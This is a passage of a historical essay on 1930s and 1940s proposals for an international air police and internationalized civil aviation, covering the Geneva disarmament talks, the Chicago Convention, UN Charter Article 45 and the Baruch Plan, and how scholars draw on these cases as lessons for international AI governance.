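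During the war, too, support for an air police did not simply follow fear of bombing. Few people campaigned for one while German bombers were attacking British cities in 1940 and 1941. George Orwell agreed with Wells that world control of the air was desirable, but objected that none of the great military powers would submit to it. Interest revived in 1944 and 1945 as the Allies neared victory and began to plan a new international order. By then the war had shown that bombing alone could not defeat a country, which gave people little reason to fear the knock-out blow more than before. German V-weapons and then the atomic bomb did renew that fear, but interest had begun to revive before either was used. In May 1944, for example, a member of Parliament told the Commons about a young man who expected an international air force to look after Britain's security.

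Overall, the timing supports Holman's explanation better on internationalism than on fear. It is also a problem for any explanation based mainly on enthusiasm for aviation. Zaidi's explanation is not quite of that kind, since he too treats liberal internationalism as a foundation of the proposals.

### Airmen and the air lobby

Several airmen supported the proposals, as one would expect if the proposals came from enthusiasm for aviation. Charlton, Mumford and Fulljames had all served in the RAF. The idea also appealed to people who were not liberals. According to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, the air police had the backing of Norman Thwaites and John Moore-Brabazon, two former Air League figures with links to the far right.

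But some airmen also feared bombing. Charlton feared the knock-out blow, and Thwaites titled his 1934 pamphlet for the New Commonwealth *The Menace of Aerial Gas Bombardment*. People who knew aircraft well may have had more faith that air power could keep the peace because they were also more convinced that it could destroy cities.

Many aviation organizations were hostile to the idea. On 8 November 1932, two days before Baldwin's speech, the Air League issued a memorandum with the Royal Aero Club and the Royal Aeronautical Society and sent it to national newspapers and every member of Parliament. The three groups wrote that abolishing military aircraft and internationalizing civil aviation would endanger Britain and prevent it from meeting its responsibilities in the empire. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* adds that the Air League became more active after J.A. Chamier became its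 secretary general in 1933. Its magazine printed a cartoon of a pacifist pasting up a poster that urged people to join the international air force and "bomb the world".

Aircraft manufacturers probably objected too. The index to Zaidi's book lists their association, the Society of British Aircraft Constructors, on one of the three pages about opposition to the air force. They had a commercial reason to object, since governments that abolished their air forces would buy fewer aircraft. Noel-Baker later blamed "air interests" for much of the failure of air disarmament at Geneva. But he was not neutral, and *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* considers the Air League's influence difficult to measure.

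Enthusiasm for aviation only partly explains the idea's appeal, since someone proud of British aviation could as easily want a larger RAF as an international force. Holman records that Harold Balfour, a Conservative MP and former fighter ace, argued that Britain must not give up its right to develop civil aviation in its own way. In June 1944, Spaight observed in *World Air Police* that the RAF would have disappeared under the British government's proposals at Geneva. Britain might then have had no air force to win the Battle of Britain, he wrote, although he acknowledged that Germany might have had none either. Enthusiasm helps to explain why internationalists chose aircraft for their police, but they wanted to take aircraft away from governments because they were internationalists.

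### Where the explanations conflict

Zaidi and Holman agree that supporters believed the airplane's power could preserve peace, and that fear helped to produce the proposals. Clifford Allen, the pacifist who founded the centrist Next Five Years Group, a policy group, expressed both the hope and the fear when he said that aviation would "either destroy or save our civilization". Zaidi used Allen's words as the title of the 2011 article.

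The two historians differ more over what liberals had to give up. Holman calls the air police an "attempted compromise between liberal ideals and military necessity", which implies that liberals accepted force reluctantly because the threat of bombers left them little choice. Zaidi argues that faith in advanced weapons was already part of their internationalism. Each description fits some campaigners. Noel-Baker tried to keep bombers out of his force and brought them back only for an emergency, which looks like a compromise. Charlton's story of bombers frightening Italy into permanent peace looks much more like liberal militarism. Zaidi says internationalists became more willing to use bombing by the mid-1930s, as the fascist threat grew, so fear of aggression may have strengthened the militarism he describes.

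### The book's sources and reception

Zaidi studied the campaigners' views through the private papers of Davies and Noel-Baker and the records of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. He also used parliamentary debates, newspapers and British government files. His bibliography includes League documents, dozens of pamphlets and a 1924 government paper on how the RAF operated in Iraq. These sources can show what politicians, officials and campaigners argued in public, and sometimes what they told one another in private.

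Zaidi's sources are less useful for showing that enthusiasm for aviation was national. His book draws on Mass Observation, a project that recorded the opinions and daily lives of ordinary people, but the project began only in 1937, after support for the air police had peaked. The book's index lists the project only in the chapters on wartime plans for civil aviation and on atomic energy. The New Commonwealth had just 1,772 members in 1936, according to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*. Holman notes that large majorities of the public supported collective security, but people could favor it without wanting an air police. Holman's evidence of fear also comes mostly from politicians and published writers, so neither historian can say with much confidence what most people thought.

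Scholars have received the book well. ICOHTEC, the International Committee for the History of Technology, split its 2022 Turriano Prize between Zaidi and Sébastien Pautet. According to LUMS, the jury called the book "extremely solid in its use of primary sources". The historians Joseph Maiolo, Adam Tooze and Jenifer Van Vleck praise Zaidi (2021) on the publisher's page, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and Zaidi thanks Maiolo in the acknowledgements. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* is better evidence of the book's influence, because it adopts Zaidi's account of liberal militarism alongside Holman's account of fear and belief in international law.

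## What became of the plans, and how writers on AI use them

### The French plan at Geneva

Governments took up the idea at the world disarmament conference, which opened at Geneva in February 1932. André Tardieu, the French war minister, announced a plan before the general debate began. He wanted governments to place airliners and bombers at the League's disposal, along with some heavy guns, large warships and submarines, and to contribute contingents to an international police force.

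The text the French Delegation (1932) submitted on 5 February sorted military aircraft by empty weight. Every state could keep the lightest, but it could keep a heavier class only if it promised to lend those aircraft to the League for use against an aggressor. The heaviest would go to the League, which would decide where to station them and who would command them. Only international airlines under the League could have large airliners, and the League could requisition their planes at any time.

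The French wrote x, y or z in place of every weight limit, so no government could tell how many aircraft it would lose. A country that suffered an illegal air attack could also take back the aircraft it had promised to the League just by notifying the League. The plan depended on compulsory arbitration, a definition of aggression and a guarantee of quick decisions, but the delegation postponed its proposals on all three. Two years later, Ponsonby was still asking in the House of Lords who would order an air police to act.

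The German delegation called the plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral", according to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, because it found no disarmament in it. Not all the French were convinced either. The historian T.R. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, quotes a private note by Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan. Aubert thought its central idea, common action against aggressors, was "unreal" except as a tactic for winning over public opinion. The plan did not win over the British or American public, and the British government ignored it.

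A later French plan was more sincere. In November 1932 the new war minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, proposed that the countries of continental Europe keep only militias and reserve their "offensive" weapons for international forces. His military chiefs complained that this would leave France defenseless, but he went ahead. Germany had already walked out of the conference in July, and the British and American governments did not see how much France was now offering.

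The conference's General Commission asked its Air Commission to study the internationalization of civil aviation, which a 1932 League of Nations paper said would serve both security and "indubitable economic interests". In February 1933 the British delegate, Anthony Eden, argued that air forces could not be abolished without international control of civil aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to *Regulation of Aviation*, a cable report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

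The British also had reservations. In March 1933 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a draft treaty that would have banned bombing from the air except for "policing", an exception that protected the RAF's air control in the empire. T.R. Davies quotes another historian, Dick Richardson, as saying that Britain's insistence on this exception made it "the laughing stock of Geneva". Germany, which had returned to the talks by March 1933, left for good that October, and the conference adjourned for the last time in June 1934.

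### British support after the conference

The best-known British endorsements of an air police came from the League of Nations Union in November 1934 and from Labour in its 1935 manifesto. By then, no working conference remained to act on them. Labour proposed the air police together with "the complete abolition of all national air forces" and effective international control of civil aviation. The manifesto committed a Labour government only to propose this to other nations, and Labour lost the election.

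Other groups were more cautious. As Holman recounts, the National Liberal Federation wanted international regulation or control of civil aviation but said only that an international police force might one day be desirable. The Next Five Years Group asked the government to consider a force limited to preventing the misuse of civil aircraft. The idea also had Conservative support, and Winston Churchill became president of the New Commonwealth's British section in 1936.

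The government would not reopen the question of an air police. In June 1935 the Liberal MP Geoffrey Mander asked about a plan for one that was still before the conference's air committee. Eden replied that pressing for more talks would serve no useful purpose until governments reached an understanding (Hansard, 1935). Griffin, the secretary of the World Airways committee, accused the government of falsely claiming that other nations would reject internationalization. The French and Spanish plans support his accusation, but the American reply at Geneva does not.

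### Sovereignty and the quarrel with Germany

The plans of the 1930s failed partly because governments would not give up control of their forces and partly because relations between the powers collapsed. The refusals came before the collapse. In December 1931, before the conference opened, the British cabinet decided to offer no security guarantees in Europe beyond those of Locarno. The United States would agree only to consult other governments if a country broke the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war. Both governments took these positions more than a year before Hitler came to power.

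The French also gave up the idea before the final break with Germany. By September 1933 they had stopped insisting that countries transfer weapons to an international force, according to T.R. Davies. They were prepared to destroy their heavy weapons instead, after a four-year trial of inspections. Germany left the disarmament conference the following month. Negotiations continued until April 1934, when the French foreign minister declared that Germany's planned military spending had made them impossible. But Hitler's proposals in those months concerned the size and supervision of German forces, not an international force.

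But these causes were connected. France wanted guarantees because it feared Germany, and French intelligence knew that Germany was already secretly rearming. Governments that distrusted their neighbors had more reason to keep their own bombers. By 1937 the novelist Aldous Huxley thought it "inconceivable" that the French and Germans, or the Americans and Japanese, would serve together in an international air police. The wartime negotiations are a better test of how much sovereignty mattered by itself, because the main governments involved were allies.

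### International airlines at Chicago

During the war, campaigners in Britain and the United States revived both the air police and the international airline. British proposals for civil aviation had a commercial purpose as well as an idealistic one. Labour set out its policy in a 1944 pamphlet, *Wings for Peace*. In a book chapter named after the pamphlet, Zaidi (2021) argues that the British wanted a powerful international organization partly to stop American airlines from spreading around the world. Most American internationalists, like their government and the aviation industry, wanted as little regulation as possible.

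Delegates from 54 states met in Chicago on 1 November 1944 to settle the rules for postwar flying. The Soviet Union declined to attend. Sand, Lyon and Pratt, in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*, describe four proposals:

- Australia and New Zealand wanted international ownership and operation of all international air services.
- Britain wanted an organization that could fix routes, the frequency of flights and fares.
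- Canada wanted one that could license international airlines.
- The United States wanted one with executive powers over technical matters but only an advisory role in economic ones.

The conference rejected the Australian and New Zealand proposal, the closest of the four to World Airways, early in its discussions. The main dispute was between the United States, which had a large stock of transport aircraft from the war, and Britain, which had neglected commercial aviation and feared the competition. The two countries reached a compromise in secret talks with Canada.

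The resulting Chicago Convention begins by recognizing that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, almost exactly as a 1919 convention had. Scheduled airlines need a country's consent to fly there. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947. ICAO sets technical standards, but according to Sand and colleagues, lawyers generally regarded these as non-binding recommendations, except over the high seas. Britain and the United States were wartime allies when they made this agreement, so hostility between them cannot explain why they kept control of their airlines.

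### Article 45 of the UN Charter

During the war, plans for an air police had wider support than plans for an international airline, though not all the supporters were internationalists. In the United States, according to *Air Power for a United Nations* (Zaidi 2021), they included a lobby that wanted peacekeeping work for the greatly enlarged aviation industry. Some British supporters hoped that Britain and the United States would police the world together. Even Spaight, who had argued against an air force under the League, now called the bomber the "ideal weapon for smothering aggression".

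The Allies drew up the plan for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (*Silicon Sovereigns*, 2025) writes that the Soviet delegation raised the possibility of an international air force, but that enthusiasm for a truly international one had already faded. The delegates settled on national contingents, which members would lend to the Security Council under special agreements. Article 43 of the 1945 UN Charter provides for these agreements.

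Article 45 of the UN Charter requires members to keep national air force contingents immediately available for combined international enforcement action, so that the UN can take urgent military measures. The Security Council, with help from the Military Staff Committee, decides how strong and how ready the contingents must be and plans their combined action. It must stay within the limits that members accept in their Article 43 agreements.

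Article 45 provides for much less than a standing UN air force. The United Nations has no aircraft, airmen or bases of its own, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto the use of force. This is closer to Cecil's 1922 scheme for earmarked squadrons than to the single force that McDougall or Noel-Baker wanted. Zaidi describes the Dumbarton Oaks plan as incorporating an international air force, which is true only if earmarked national squadrons count as one.

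Even the contingents never materialized. Chesterman notes that governments have not concluded a single agreement under Article 43, and in 1948 the Military Staff Committee reported that it could not complete its work. Holman blames the Cold War. That is plausible, because governments had already accepted the principle of lending forces, which avoided a larger surrender of sovereignty. But they chose to keep their air forces national at Dumbarton Oaks, while they were still allies. The Cold War therefore better explains why they did not carry out the weaker plan than why they rejected an international air force.

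### From aircraft to the atomic bomb

After Hiroshima, internationalists took up the cause of controlling atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the main proposals in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The most detailed American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, assumed that inspections would not be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's supply of fissionable raw materials and have a monopoly on all work with military uses.

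Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, presented a tougher version in June. His plan would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and imposed swift punishment on violators, possibly including atomic attack. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up much. The Soviet Union proposed instead to keep the veto and destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. By December, when ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

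### Lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and his co-author, Allan Dafoe, studied these negotiations to find lessons for governing powerful new technologies, including AI. They chose atomic energy because people recognized its power as soon as governments revealed it, many saw it as a threat to human existence, and it depended on complex, fast-moving science. It also involved an arms race. In a footnote, they say the "next best analogy may be" the attempt to control aviation, and cite Zaidi's 2011 article. But they draw their lessons from the Baruch Plan and the other atomic proposals.

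Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is that governments may seriously consider radical proposals if a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. In 1945 and 1946 people had just lived through a world war and seen atomic bombs destroy two cities. Support for such proposals can come from unexpected people. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, had taken a hard line with the Soviet Union but adopted a cooperative plan once he realized that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such support may be cynical or short-lived, that secrecy can do harm, and that attempts at cooperation also carry risks.

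In making this case, they say that no other armaments drew such radical proposals in the 1940s. The Soviet suggestion at Dumbarton Oaks is at least a partial exception, although it led only to national contingents. Atomic energy may therefore have been less unusual than they imply.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge limits to their comparison. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. AI is also easier to obtain and harder to verify, and its dangers may not be obvious before governments try to control it. They add that the atomic negotiations are in some ways a single case, which one large shock could have changed. They therefore recommend studying how people made decisions at the time instead of relying mainly on the outcome.

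Other writers do draw lessons from the outcome, but they disagree. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity, so AI agreements should make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, though Galilei is openly unsure which lessons matter most. The Baruch Plan's failure is compatible with either conclusion. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, so it is hard to say which change would have saved the plan.

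*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because writers can use it to warn against policies that would not work and to make ambitious ones easier to discuss. Hatz also lists aviation among the technologies often compared with AI, but the review covers only works that use nuclear history, so it does not measure how common the aviation comparison is.

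### Aviation in writing on AI

Chesterman gives the history of aviation more attention in *Silicon Sovereigns*, which reviews Zaidi's book with two others to see what earlier technologies can teach about governing AI. The application to AI is mostly Chesterman's own, because, as he notes, Zaidi's book mentions AI only once, in a sentence on its last page. There Zaidi writes that AI, like aviation and atomic energy, offers economic growth, arms races "and possibly the extinction of the human race".

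Chesterman thinks current proposals to have experts govern AI reflect the old faith in international experts. Both earlier campaigns failed, he writes, but the more modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy that followed echoed them. He mainly compares AI with nuclear energy, however. Nuclear energy uses particular materials and a well-defined set of techniques, whereas AI is a vague term for something with very wide uses. Chesterman argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but by 2025 he saw no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

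Chesterman's larger concern is the power of technology companies. Users have reason to restrain them but little leverage, and the companies have little interest in using their own leverage to restrain themselves. The United Nations is poorly suited to deal with them because it is an organization of states and often opposes direct participation by private firms. In 2025, he also thought that AI had not yet produced evidence of harm as vivid as Hiroshima. He feared that governments might create strong institutions only after a first AI emergency, perhaps too late to prevent a second.

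Writers on AI also use a different part of aviation's history, the failure of attempts to limit bombing. BlueDot Impact's course reading *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an extract from *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons. Scharre asks why European powers bombed each other's cities in the Second World War but refrained from using poison gas against each other. He answers that "no gas" was a simple rule, while a rule that allowed some bombing but protected civilians was not. His argument is about how to write a ban, and it does not depend on an international body owning or commanding the weapons.

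*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modeled partly on ICAO and on the bodies that deal with shipping and financial crime. The organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that met them, leaving national regulators to oversee companies. Member states would enforce the standards by refusing imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

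The organization would not own AI systems, have its own forces or cover military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect slower progress. ICAO is a much weaker institution than the ones Griffin and Noel-Baker wanted, and governments created it after rejecting international ownership at Chicago. Its record is evidence about whether countries will accept common technical standards, but only weak evidence about whether they would hand over a powerful technology to an international body.
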